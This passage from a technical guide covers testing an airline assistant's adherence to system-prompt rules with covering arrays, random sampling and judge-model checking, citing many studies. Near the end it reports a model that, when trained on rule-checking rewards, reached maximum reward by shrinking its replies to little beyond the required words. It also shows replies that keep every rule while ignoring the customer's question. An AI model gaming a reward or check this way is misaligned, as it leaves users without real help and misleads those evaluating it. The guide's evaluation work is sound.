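A set of tests can also cover fewer combinations than it appears to. In *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing*, Fögen and Lichter (2018) describe *input masking*, in which an invalid value triggers a program's error handling, so the other values in the test go unexamined. They found that 51 of 434 failures in a life insurance system involved invalid values or invalid combinations.

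A missing booking reference can have the same effect on the airline's tests. If a customer omits the reference, asks for an excluded refund and mentions an injury, the assistant shouldn't refuse the refund yet, so the airline can't learn from this test whether the assistant can follow C3 and P2 together. The airline needs another test in which the customer gives the reference.

### Criticism of pairwise testing as a default

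The NIST researchers don't consider testing pairs of conditions sufficient for critical software. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* warns that pairwise testing may miss "10% to 40% or more of system bugs". *Pairwise Testing* (Bach and Schroeder, 2006) goes further and rejects the method's reputation as a best practice, although Bach calls combinatorial testing one of his favorite things.

Carefully chosen combinations may not find more faults than random ones. Schroeder, Bolaki and Gopu (2004), in *Comparing the fault detection effectiveness of n-way and random test suites*, planted faults in software and found no significant difference between the two methods. The random tests had covered nearly as many combinations by chance. Ghandehari, Czerwonka and colleagues (2014) describe the results of such comparisons as conflicting. Unlike a random set of the same size, though, a designed set guarantees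 that every pair is included.

Pairwise testing fares better against tests that people choose by hand. *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes ten projects in which two teams tested the same application, one with its usual methods and the other with pairwise tests. The pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more defects in total. Justin Hunter, who ran the comparison, founded a company that sells a combinatorial testing tool.

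Designing the tests can also distract from using the product. In DevelopSense's *Pairwise Testing* (2007), a tester recalls spending a long time on a table of pairs before trying the software. A senior manager liked the table because it would impress the auditors. The software had so many serious faults that the pairwise tests were a waste of time. A commenter defends pairwise testing as a way to start exploring a suspected interaction, or to agree on a budget for a first round of tests.

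This is a reason for the airline to try each rule and hold some ordinary conversations before testing combinations. If the assistant usually ignores F3, testing hundreds of carefully chosen combinations will mostly reveal the same missing case number.

### Two assumptions a language model may break

In the failure counts, a combination of conditions either triggers a failure or doesn't, so testing each combination once is enough. But a language model can pass a test once and fail it the next time. If L1 and L2 together cause a breach in 10% of replies, a single test of that pair will miss the problem nine times out of ten.

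Smith and colleagues had a milder version of this difficulty because their planner made some choices at random. They treated the seed, the number that determines those choices, as another factor and tested three values. This works best when the same seed reproduces the same run, but an operator can't always count on that with a commercial language model.

The counts also assume that particular conditions cause each failure. A language model might instead fail because it has too many rules, whichever they are. This is a realistic possibility, since Vasileva found that pass rates fell as rules were added. Suppose the airline's assistant exceeds the word limit whenever F1 and any nine other rules are in the prompt. That failure needs ten conditions, well above the six in the software records. Only 79 of the 4,096 subsets contain ten or more rules, so a small set of prompts that covers every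 pair, or even every group of three, might include none of them. Testing the full prompt once would trigger the failure.

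## Choosing which combinations of rules to test

Testing every pair of rules instead of every subset can reduce the number of prompts from thousands to fewer than ten. Testers usually choose these prompts with a covering array. In software testing, these arrays are used for settings that are often interchangeable, such as the choice of browser. Testers have to adapt the method for rules in a system prompt, because each added rule gives the model more to do.

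### Covering arrays

A *covering array* is a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor. It has strength t if, in any t columns, every combination of settings occurs in at least one row. This array has strength 2 and covers three of the airline's rules, each of which is either in the prompt (on) or left out (off):

| Test | F1 | L1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on |
| 2 | on | off | off |
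| 3 | off | on | off |
| 4 | off | off | on |

Any two columns contain all four combinations: on and on, on and off, off and on, off and off. This takes at least four prompts, because each prompt covers only one combination for a given pair of rules. Testing every subset of the three rules would take eight prompts.

Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give an exact formula for on/off factors at strength 2. The largest number of factors that N tests can handle is

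C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Tests (N) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most factors | 3 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 56 | 126 |

Six tests can handle only ten factors, so the airline's twelve rules need seven. Thirty rules need only eight.

The number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. Two rules with identical columns would never appear without each other, and two with opposite columns would never appear together. Each rule therefore needs its own pattern of on and off, and each extra test doubles the number of possible patterns. Not all patterns can be used in the same array, but with six or more tests, adding two nearly quadruples the number of rules the array can cover.

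### Seven prompts for twelve rules

Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, describe a standard way to build the smallest array. With seven tests, the first prompt contains every rule. Each rule then goes into two of the other six prompts, and no two rules go into the same two. There are 15 ways to choose two prompts from six, which is why seven tests can handle 15 rules. For the airline, the result might be:

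| Prompt | Rules | Rule count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All twelve | 12 |
| 2 | F1, F2, F3, L1 | 4 |
| 3 | L2, L3, C1, C2 | 4 |
| 4 | F1, L2, C3, P1 | 4 |
| 5 | F2, L3, P2, P3 | 4 |
| 6 | F3, C1, C3, P2 | 4 |
| 7 | L1, C2, P1, P3 | 4 |

Any two rules appear together in prompt 1. Each rule is also in two of the six smaller prompts, and no two rules share the same pair, so each appears at least once without the other. Together, two rules appear in at most four of the smaller prompts, so at least two prompts contain neither.

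Testers can use a function in the free mathematics software SageMath to build the smallest on/off array for pairs. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) documents the function.

### How tools build other arrays

Finding the smallest array is much harder at higher strengths or when factors have more than two settings. According to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, practical tools use methods that produce nearly optimal arrays. Many of these methods are greedy, which means that they make the best choice at each step without looking ahead. One is the IPOG algorithm documented by NIST, which belongs to a family called "in-parameter-order" because it adds one factor at a time. For pairs, the basic procedure is:

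1. Write a row for every combination of the first two factors.
2. Add a column for the next factor. In each row, choose the setting that covers the most new pairs.
3. If any pairs are still missing, add rows that contain them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining factor.

Starting with F1 and L1 and then adding C2 gives the four-row array above, with no pairs missing. Adding P3 gives:

| Test | F1 | L1 | C2 | P3 | New pairs covered |
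|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on | 3 |
| 2 | on | off | off | off | 3 |
| 3 | off | on | off | on | 2 |
| 4 | off | off | on | off | 2 |
| 5 | either | on | either | off | 1 |
| 6 | either | off | either | on | 1 |

In test 3, P3 would have covered two new pairs whether it was on or off, and the tie was broken by setting it to "on". After four tests, P3 had never been off while L1 was on, or on while L1 was off. One test can't cover both of those pairs, so the array needs two more tests.

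The smallest array for four rules has only five tests. Turning P3 off in tests 2, 3 and 4 would have left three pairs uncovered, and one more test could have covered all three. The greedy method didn't produce this array because test 4 would have covered only one new pair. An extra test or two rarely matters to an operator, but running a tool several times with the factors in different orders and keeping the smallest result may avoid them.

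### Forbidden combinations

Some combinations are impossible or pointless to test. For example, a conversation can't include a complaint about a refused refund if the customer never asked for one. Tools such as NIST's ACTS let the tester list forbidden combinations. They then exclude these from the pairs to cover and avoid them when they generate each test.

Forbidding some combinations can rule out others. If a complaint about a refund requires a refund request, and a refund request requires a booking, then such a complaint can't occur without a booking. A tool that didn't deduce this would keep trying to cover an impossible pair. Serra and colleagues show how to deduce such consequences beforehand. They also note that forbidden pairs make finding the smallest array NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

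The array needn't become much larger. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two network types and two databases. One restriction reduces the 36 possible configurations to 34, and nine tests cover every valid pair.

A tester shouldn't build an array and then delete its invalid tests, because those tests also cover valid pairs. If prompt 1 were deleted from the airline's seven prompts, the rules in 30 of the 66 pairs would never appear together.

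### What a covering array leaves uncontrolled

Each of the airline's seven prompts contains either four rules or twelve. L1 and P2 are one of the 30 pairs that depend on prompt 1. If the assistant replies in the wrong language only in tests of prompt 1, the cause could be P2 or the load of eleven other rules, and this array can't show which.

A covering array may also leave out the prompt that the operator plans to deploy. Swapping "on" and "off" throughout a covering array gives another valid array, and Lawrence and colleagues describe the swapped version. With that version, the airline would have one prompt with no rules and six prompts with eight rules each. These would still cover every pair, but the airline would never test more than eight rules at once, and it would have nothing to check in the prompt with no rules.

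The easiest solution is to add the full prompt as an extra test. Alternatively, the tester can choose one row and swap "on" and "off" throughout every column that is off in that row, which turns the row into the full prompt. Serra and colleagues prove that such swaps never invalidate a strength-2 array without forbidden pairs.

An airline with a finished prompt doesn't need to switch rules off at all. It can keep all twelve in place and build an array from the seven conversation factors described earlier. Nine conversations, out of 288 possible kinds, cover every pair of settings:

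| Test | Language | Reply tested | Asks for a price | Wants an excluded refund | Booking reference | Injury | Asks for something forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | First | Yes | Yes | Given | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Spanish | Fourth | Yes | Yes | Given | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | German | Eighth | Yes | Yes | Given | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | English | Fourth | Yes | No | Missing | No | No |
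| 5 | English | Eighth | No | Yes | Missing | No | No |
| 6 | Spanish | First | No | No | Given | No | No |
| 7 | Spanish | Eighth | No | No | Missing | Yes | No |
| 8 | German | First | No | No | Missing | No | Yes |
| 9 | German | Fourth | No | No | Missing | No | No |

Nine is the minimum because three languages and three reply positions already make nine pairs.

Tests 1 to 3 happen to include an injured customer who gives the booking reference and wants an excluded refund. As an earlier example showed, these three conditions together could make the word limit impossible to keep. But an array of strength 2 doesn't guarantee that any particular three conditions occur together. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the injury column gives an equally valid array in which this customer never appears. If a tester already suspects that three conditions cause a problem together, adding a test for them is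 safer than relying on the array.

### Keeping the rule count fixed

Research on interactions requires leaving rules out, and the results are easier to interpret if every prompt has the same number of rules. A *covering design* is a collection of equal-sized sets in which every pair of items appears together in at least one set. It guarantees less than a covering array, which also requires cases where each item appears without the other and where both are absent.

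For the airline, divide the twelve rules into four groups of three and make a prompt from every two groups. This gives six prompts of six rules each. If the groups are the original ones, the prompts are:

- Format and language
- Format and content
- Format and procedure
- Language and content
- Language and procedure
- Content and procedure

Six prompts can cover all 66 pairs of twelve rules if the rules are split into four groups of three and each prompt combines two groups. Two rules from different groups then appear together in one prompt, and two rules from the same group appear together in three. Fewer six-rule prompts wouldn't be enough. Each prompt pairs a given rule with only five others, so every rule must appear in at least three prompts to be paired with all eleven. Twelve rules appearing three times each fill 36 places, which requires six prompts of six rules.

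The original groups are a poor choice, however, because four of the rules are conditional. The prompt that joins format and language has six rules that always apply, while the prompt that joins content and procedure has only two. The rule count is the same, but the number of rules that the model has to follow in a typical reply is not. These groups each contain one conditional rule:

- F1, L1, C1
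- F2, L2, P1
- F3, C2, P2
- L3, C3, P3

Every prompt made from two of these groups has four rules that always apply and two conditional ones.

Another weakness is that rules in the same group always appear together or not at all. If L1 made the assistant break F1, the six prompts wouldn't show that the assistant obeys F1 more often without L1. Running both sets of prompts, one for each grouping, solves this because no two rules share a group in both. The twelve prompts contain six rules each and cover all four on/off combinations of every pair of rules. Keeping the rule count fixed therefore takes five more prompts than the seven-prompt array.

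The results still apply only to prompts with six rules. They would miss an interaction that appears only when the prompt has twelve rules, so the airline would also need to test the full prompt.

### When random choice is good enough

Choosing six rules at random for each prompt is simpler than making a covering design. Each pair has a 23% chance of appearing in a given prompt, so six prompts cover about 52 of the 66 pairs on average (79%). The tester would need about 28 prompts for a 95% chance of covering all 66.

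If the number of rules per prompt may vary, the tester can flip a coin to decide whether to include each rule in each prompt. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings (both rules present, only the first, only the second, or neither), which makes 264 settings to cover. A random prompt has a 3/4 chance of missing a given setting, so the chance that thirty prompts all miss it is (3/4)³⁰, or about 1 in 5,600. Thirty random prompts therefore have at least a 95% chance of covering all 264 settings.

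The next table extends this calculation to higher strengths. The sizes of the smallest arrays come from Lawrence and colleagues, who give a range where the exact minimum was unknown.

| Strength | Settings to cover | Smallest array | Random prompts for a 95% chance of full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 264 | 7 | 30 |
| 3 | 1,760 | 15 | 79 |
| 4 | 7,920 | 24 | 186 |
| 5 | 25,344 | 48–64 | 414 |
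| 6 | 59,136 | 96–128 | 888 |

For pairs, the array saves 23 prompts, which is a small number if each test is one short reply, especially since the airline will need to run each combination several times anyway. The tester can also extend a random set simply by adding prompts. Likewise, Schroeder and colleagues found that random tests detected about as many planted faults as designed ones.

At strength 4, the array saves 162 prompts. Arrays also save more work when each test takes more work. If each test is a conversation with eight assistant replies and a person has to read them all, that person reads 56 replies for 7 tests and 240 for 30.

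Designed tests have the greatest advantage over a random sample of real conversations when triggers are rare. Suppose one customer in 200 mentions an injury, one in 50 wants an excluded refund, and the two are unrelated. Both then occur in one conversation in 10,000, so a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one such conversation. Three of the airline's nine designed conversations include both. A tester can get some of the same benefit by choosing each factor's setting at random, with equal probability.

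### Measuring the coverage of existing tests

An operator may already have a set of tests, such as past complaints or conversations written by its staff. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues (2013), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, suggest measuring how many combinations such a set covers and adding tests for the missing ones. There are several ways to measure coverage. In one of their examples, four tests of four on/off factors cover 19 of the 24 possible settings of pairs of factors, or 79%. A stricter measure counts only the pairs of factors that are tested in all four on/off combinations. Two of the six pairs are, so coverage by this measure is 33%.

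Large sets of tests can have high coverage even if nobody planned it. Engineers used their own judgment to write more than 7,000 tests for each of three spacecraft systems. Kuhn and colleagues analyzed one such set and found that it included every possible combination of values for 82% of pairs of variables.

They also calculate the coverage of *base-choice testing*, in which each test changes one factor from a standard starting point. With on/off factors, it always covers 75% of pair settings. The airline would test the full prompt and then twelve more prompts, each missing one rule. This misses only the pair settings in which both rules are absent, which matter least because a model can't break a rule it hasn't received. Every prompt has eleven or twelve rules, close to the number the airline will deploy. This may be a better choice than the seven-prompt array for an operator that wants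 to know whether removing a rule would help.

Coverage is worth measuring because it is related to finding faults. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source programs and found that the share of setting combinations covered validly predicted how well a set detected faults. But these were conventional programs, and an array shows only which combinations the tester has tried. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial methods don't predict how a model will behave when several changes are combined.

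### Trials on language models

Researchers have tried combinatorial testing on language models since at least 2023. None of the following trials switched an operator's rules on and off, so they give only indirect evidence about how well the method would work for system prompts.

The earliest study, *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (Garn, Kampel and Leithner, 2023), took sentences from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and replaced words in them with synonyms, using pairwise arrays to choose which synonyms to combine. Tests on two early models, T5 and LLaMA, showed that the method was workable.

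Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, changed the order of the answers in multiple-choice questions to see whether GPT-3.5 Turbo would choose a different answer. Four answers can be arranged in 24 ways, but the researchers used six arrangements, chosen so that any three answers appear in every possible order. Across eight subjects, the share of questions on which the model changed its answer at least once ranged from 21% (marketing) to 98% (algebra).

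The researchers also tested all 23 alternatives to the original order for four of the subjects. Testing the six arrangements had found 78% to 100% of the questions on which any of the 23 changed the answer. This is a good result for about a quarter of the tests, but the comparison didn't include six arrangements chosen at random, which might have done as well. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same arrangement, so the order may not have caused every change. They suggest that arrays for language models should cover each combination more than once.

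Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, compared an array of strength 4 with random tests. They tested six models on unsafe requests, and several versions of an in-car assistant, including an industrial system from BMW, on requests for places to visit. Each test combined features such as politeness, slang, type of restaurant and missing words. In the safety tests, the array found about as many failures as random combinations did.

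Their own method, STELLAR, found 2.5 times as many failures as the existing methods on average. It starts with random tests, keeps those that come closest to making the model fail, and creates new tests by mixing and changing their features. However, such a search can keep finding similar failures. When the researchers grouped the failures by type, random tests and the array had found more types than STELLAR for four of the six models in the safety tests. For GPT-5-Chat, which failed least often, STELLAR found slightly more types. A search like this suits an airline that wants many examples of a known weakness, but random tests or an array may give a better overview of the ways its model can fail.

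The clearest comparison is in *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which tested every combination and could then check what a smaller set would have missed. It asked models questions about images, blurring or otherwise damaging the image and adding errors to the question. Five kinds of change to the image and five to the question, each at four strengths, gave 400 combinations per question. Among questions they had answered correctly under each change alone, two Qwen models got between 26% and 29% wrong under at least one combination, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests.

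The table shows the share of these vulnerable questions that different ways of choosing 25 tests would have found.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise array (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that other models had failed most often | 80% | 80% |

The arrays did better than random choice but worse than testing the strongest changes first. Wan and Wang explain that the failures tended to depend on a particular kind and strength of change to both the image and the question. Those are four factors, and a pairwise array covers only two at a time. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and damaged images differ greatly from airline rules. Still, the last row suggests that an airline changing models should start by testing the combinations its previous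 model failed.

*AdaT2* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the airline's situation. It tested customer-service agents from a later version of τ-bench, including its airline agent. Some tests were based on a single statement about the agent's policy. Others paired a statement with a change to the test, such as leaving out a required detail. In one experiment, 126 statements and 91 changes gave 11,466 pairs, of which the program could try at most 400. Many pairs made no sense, such as setting a number to zero in a request that contained no number.

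The program learned from each attempt which changes were likely to produce a usable test. It needed about 52 attempts to write 50 airline tests from pairs of statements, while random choice needed about 75. Tests from the two methods were about equally likely to be valid, so the main benefit was fewer wasted attempts. In a separate experiment, the researchers created eight faulty agents, each by rewriting one passage of the airline's policy. A set of 300 tests detected all eight faults, but the same method detected only four of eight in a retail agent. Since half of the 300 tests came from single statements, the experiment doesn't show how much the pairs contributed.

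### Why coverage tests don't give the failure rate in use

The share of coverage tests that fail can differ from the share of customers who will receive a faulty reply. Suppose the airline's assistant breaks a rule in 40% of replies to customers who mention an injury and 4% of replies to everyone else. If half the tests mention an injury, 22% of them will fail. If one real customer in 200 mentions an injury, the failure rate in use will be about 4.2%. The tests can also understate the failure rate, for example if the assistant often leaves out the currency code and prices come up more often in customers' questions than in the tests.

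*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with DistilBERT, a small model that classified movie reviews as positive or negative. On one set of reviews, the model was wrong 7.75% of the time. A random sample of 200 contained about 17 errors, close to the true rate. When the researchers favored reviews on which the model was less confident, a sample of the same size contained about 85 errors. Favoring those reviews is useful for finding errors, but using 85 out of 200 as an estimate of the error rate would give more than five times the true rate.

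The tester can correct for this if every kind of conversation had a known chance of selection. Each result gets a weight equal to the conversation's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. In the injury example, tests with an injury get a weight of 0.005 ÷ 0.5 = 0.01, and the others get 0.995 ÷ 0.5 = 1.99. If 40 of 100 tests with an injury fail and 4 of 100 without one fail, the estimate is

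(40 × 0.01 + 4 × 1.99) ÷ 200 = 4.2%

This correction doesn't work for a covering array in general. The nine conversations above leave out 279 of the 288 possible kinds, and weighting can't make up for kinds the airline never tested.

The airline therefore needs a second sample, which it should draw at random from real conversations and run with the full prompt. Random sampling is simple, and Asgari and colleagues found that it was often among the most accurate ways to estimate the error rate. Before launch, the airline could use conversations between customers and its human agents, although people may write differently to a machine. After launch, it can draw a new sample from customers' conversations with the assistant.

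## Checking each rule in a response

After each test, a checker has to decide which of the applicable rules the reply followed, and it will sometimes be wrong. An error rate that would hardly matter for one rule can badly distort the all-rules pass rate, because a reply with nine applicable rules gives the checker nine chances to make a mistake.

### Programs, judge models and people

A program applies a fixed test, such as counting words or searching for a name. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same text. A *judge model* is a language model that reads a reply and a rule and decides whether the reply follows the rule. Judge models can assess meaning, which most programs can't, but their verdicts are less reliable. People are the slowest option, since 1,000 replies with nine applicable rules each need 9,000 verdicts. The airline should save people for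 hard cases and for checking the verdicts of programs and judge models.

| Rules | Suitable checker | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| F1, F2, F3 | Program | Missing a bullet list typed with dashes |
| L1 | Language-detection program | Misjudging very short replies |
| L2 | Program with a word list for each language | Missing a form that isn't on the list |
| L3 | Program | Failing a surname written without its accent |
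| C1 | Program to find numbers, judge model to decide which are prices | Taking "23 kg" for a price |
| C2 | Program with a list of airlines, judge model for indirect mentions | Missing "the carrier you flew with last time" |
| C3, P1, P2 | Judge model | Accepting a vague offer of "further help" as an offer of a human agent |
| P3 | Judge model, with people for borderline cases | Taking the airline's own compensation policy for legal advice |

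Programs can check the six format and language rules without human help, but they may pass replies that follow a rule's wording but not its purpose. Vasileva found that 82% of the replies that passed a rule requiring code blocks had empty blocks. Reading a few dozen passing replies is enough to find a loophole this common.

### Recording rules that do not apply

Counting untriggered rules as kept can hide a complete failure. Suppose five of 1,000 customers mention an injury and the assistant offers none of them a human agent. If the airline marks P2 as kept instead of not applicable in the other 995 conversations, P2's pass rate is 99.5% when it should be 0%. The same mistake would raise the per-rule rate for the five sample replies in the first section from 43/46 (93%) to 57/60 (95%). It wouldn't change the all-rules rate, because a reply can't break a rule that wasn't triggered.

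Wrongly recording a rule as not applicable is worse, because it leaves a breach out of both rates. If a judge model doesn't classify "your fare doesn't allow this" as a refusal, it won't flag the reply for failing to cite the fare rule. For C3, the airline should therefore ask the judge separately whether the reply refuses a refund and, if so, whether it cites the fare rule. P1 and P2 depend on the customer's message, so the test itself can record whether they apply.

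Some rules depend on each other. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that asks for a game's age rating and then an explanation that is under 50 characters and unemotional. The reply gives only the rating. In the human labels, this breaks three rules, because the reply has no explanation and therefore no short or unemotional one. A tester could instead count only the missing explanation as a breach and mark the length and tone rules as not applicable, which would raise the reply's per-rule score from 2/5 to 2/3. Either convention works if the tester applies it consistently.

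"Not applicable" also differs from "can't tell". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gave judges a single option for both on some criteria and left those answers out of the scores. An airline should keep them separate. If a judge can't tell whether a reply cites the right fare rule, it may not have the list of fare rules, and a person should check.

### How checker errors add up

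A checker can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a verdict of "broken" on a rule that the reply kept. A *miss* is a verdict of "kept" on a rule that it broke. Let p be the share of rules kept, a the share of kept rules that the checker wrongly fails, and m the share of broken rules that it misses. If breaches and checker errors are all independent, a reply with n applicable rules passes with probability

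(p(1 − a) + (1 − p)m)ⁿ

| Applicable rules | Measured rate if every rule is kept and the checker wrongly fails 2% | True rate if 5% of rules are broken | Measured rate if the checker misses half of those breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 88% |
| 9 | 83% | 63% | 80% |
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 60% |
| 40 | 45% | 13% | 36% |

If a checker raises a false alarm on 2% of the rules an assistant obeys, an assistant that obeys all 20 of its rules will appear to break at least one in about a third of its responses. If the assistant breaks 5% of the rules, and the checker misses half of those breaches but raises no false alarms, about 60% of responses will appear to obey every rule when only 36% do.

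The two errors can also cancel out. With 20 rules, 5% of them broken, and both error rates from the table, the measured share of replies that obey every rule is 41%, close to the true 36%. But about two in five of the replies that pass contain a breach. A realistic overall pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

If each reply is checked against nine rules, the checker can raise a false alarm only about once in 450 checks if it is to wrongly fail no more than 2% of perfect replies. A good program can manage this, but a judge model probably can't. People can remove most false alarms by rereading every reported failure, since there are usually few. Broken rules that the checker missed are harder to find because they are scattered among the passes.

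Real errors also tend to cluster. If the word list for L2 lacks a German form of "guarantee", the program will miss that form every time. Clustering makes the formula less accurate, but fixing one mistake can therefore remove many errors.

### How often judge models miss a breach

Harada and colleagues scored ManyIFEval with programs and with GPT-4o as a judge. The table gives the all-rules pass rates.

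| Rules | Programs | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

At ten rules, the judge's figure is three times the programs' figure. The rate falls by 36 points when programs check the rules, but by only 16 when the judge does. If failures were independent and the judge raised no false alarms, it must have missed about 62% of breaches at five rules and 71% at ten. Many of these rules concern exact counts or formats, which programs check well, and GPT-4o is an old model, so a current judge checking P2 would probably do better.

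In the ScaledIF study, Elder and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B was right about 73% of the time when it judged whether a reply had followed a rule. A checker that passed everything would have scored about the same, because the same model followed 66% of rules when given ten and 88% when given two. The judge's errors also made it less useful for choosing between replies. When it picked the best of five rewritten replies, the share of rules followed at ten rules rose from 66% to 70%, compared with 75% when programs picked.

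Newer judges have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues tested judges on 653 human-labeled constraints, of which replies had fully met 555. A judge that always answered "yes" would have been right 85.0% of the time. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85.8%, and most scored below 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83% of the time but was the best at telling apart constraints that were met, partly met and not met. Judges usually marked partly met constraints as met. For the airline, a judge might pass a reply that names the fare but not the fare rule.

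*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges find broken constraints, using F1, a score that combines the share of breaches a judge finds with the share of its reported breaches that are real. On instructions that included system prompts, people scored 0.74, Gemini 3 Pro 0.66, GPT-5.1 0.60 and the small model Qwen-2.5-7B 0.22. Judges did worse as the number of constraints rose, and worse on subjective constraints such as style. The human score shows that some of these verdicts are hard for anyone. But an airline that uses a very small judge to save money may find few breaches.

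### One rule at a time or all at once

A tester can ask a judge about every rule in one request or send a separate request for each. Rao and Callison-Burch mainly used separate requests, because a judge's assessment of one criterion can influence its verdicts on the others. Their main conclusions about how the judges compare didn't change when they ran the judges on whole lists. Separate requests needn't cost much more for the airline, because only half of its rules need a judge.

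There is better evidence for showing the judge less text. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 305 human-labeled verdicts about long documents in which each rule applied to one section. Replies had followed the rule in 227 cases and broken it in 78. The table compares judges' results when they were given the original request and the whole document with their results when they were given a short request and only the text that the rule covered.

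| Judge and text shown | Misses (of 78) | False alarms (of 227) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, whole document | 68 | 3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, relevant text | 45 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole document | 74 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, relevant text | 29 | 96 |

Both judges missed far fewer breaches when they saw only the relevant text. But Qwen2.5-32B then wrongly marked 42% of the rules that the replies had followed as broken, and even the better judge missed 58% of breaches. The airline would probably gain less from this method because its replies are under 120 words, but the method could help when a tester checks one reply in a long conversation.

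Asking about all rules together also makes each verdict depend on how the tester arranges the list. When Lee and colleagues reordered or reformatted the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, 3% to 11% of verdicts changed. The changes were about as likely to correct an error as to introduce one. When they asked commercial judges the same question five times with random variation switched on, the answer changed at least once for 3% to 15% of constraints. Adding a thirteenth rule to a shared list could therefore alter the verdicts on the first twelve.

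The wording of a ban needs care, because "yes" could mean that the reply obeyed the ban or contained the forbidden thing. *Autorubric* (2026), the software that Rao and Callison-Burch used, has the tester mark whether each criterion describes something desirable or a mistake. The judge prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) specifies that a good reply should get "false" on an undesirable criterion. The prompt also requires a written critique before the verdict, which gives a person something to examine later. For P3, the airline could ask, "Does the reply say what the law entitles the customer to?" and have its software record "yes" as a breach.

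### Making sure the checker reads the right text

Even an accurate checker gives wrong results if it checks the wrong text. Vasileva told models to put their answers between tags and scored the text inside. Twelve of 15 models used the tags at least 90% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. If a reply had several pairs of tags, the software scored the last pair, in case the model had revised its answer. It scored the whole reply if there were no tags, and the text after the opening tag if there was no closing one. It also removed bold, italics and headings, which could cause errors in programs that check individual characters.

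Output limits can affect a model's ranking more than the rules do. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens (the pieces of words that models process). Its reasoning had used up much of the smaller limit.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, also found that some replies contained leaked reasoning or repeated text. A program flagged 72 replies in which a long sentence appeared more than once. In 43 of them, Eliav recovered a complete essay from the surrounding text and scored that instead. The other 29 never reached the required closing sentence and counted as failures. Some replies from Gemini Flash contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model checking its own compliance.

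Recovering the essay makes sense when a researcher wants to know what a model can do. An airline's customers would see the leaked reasoning, so the airline should score exactly what appears in the chat window. If its live system removes certain tags, the test should remove them too. A reply that was cut off counts as a failure if the live system has the same length limit. If only the test has that limit, the tester should raise it and rerun the conversation.

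Refusals need a separate label. In Vasileva's study, about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on prompts with a valid answer were refusals. A short refusal can follow most of the airline's rules, so the rule checks might barely reveal it. The judge's output can also be faulty. In the study by Lee and colleagues, one small judge often broke the required answer format when the prompt changed. If a verdict is unreadable, the tester should ask the judge again or send the case to a person rather than count it as a pass or a fail.

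### Replies that keep every rule and fail the customer

Suppose a customer gives the booking reference and asks what an extra bag costs. The reply "Thank you for your message, Ms. Ortega. 48213" doesn't answer the question, but it follows all eight rules that apply. It is short, has no bullets, uses the surname and ends with the case number. C1 doesn't apply because the reply states no price.

Training can push models toward such replies. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding it for following rules that programs could check. After 180 training steps it was earning the maximum reward, but its median reply had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. Some replies contained little besides the required words. This didn't happen when the reward also covered what the document was supposed to discuss.

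Without such training the problem is rarer but still occurs. Elder and colleagues had a judge check whether each reply was related to the user's question. None of 538 replies failed this check with two rules, but 22 failed with eight and 20 with ten. They left the failed replies out of their results, which is reasonable for studying rules, but an operator should count them as failures.

Rules can also make a model worse at the task while it is trying to do it. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured this with a metric called SustainScore:

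1. Give a model tasks in mathematics, question answering or programming, and keep only those it solves.
2. Derive five rules from each correct answer, covering its length, keywords, style, method and structure. The answer already obeys these rules, so they don't make the task impossible.
3. Give the model the same task with the rules added. SustainScore is the share of tasks that it still solves.

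The best of 21 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 91.4% on average. GPT-4.1 mini scored only 76.3%, and 50.8% on programming, although it followed 90.9% of the instructions in IFEval. In a separate test with one to 16 required keywords, eight models used about 94% of the keywords but solved only 84% of the mathematics problems. Most of the loss came with the first five keywords.

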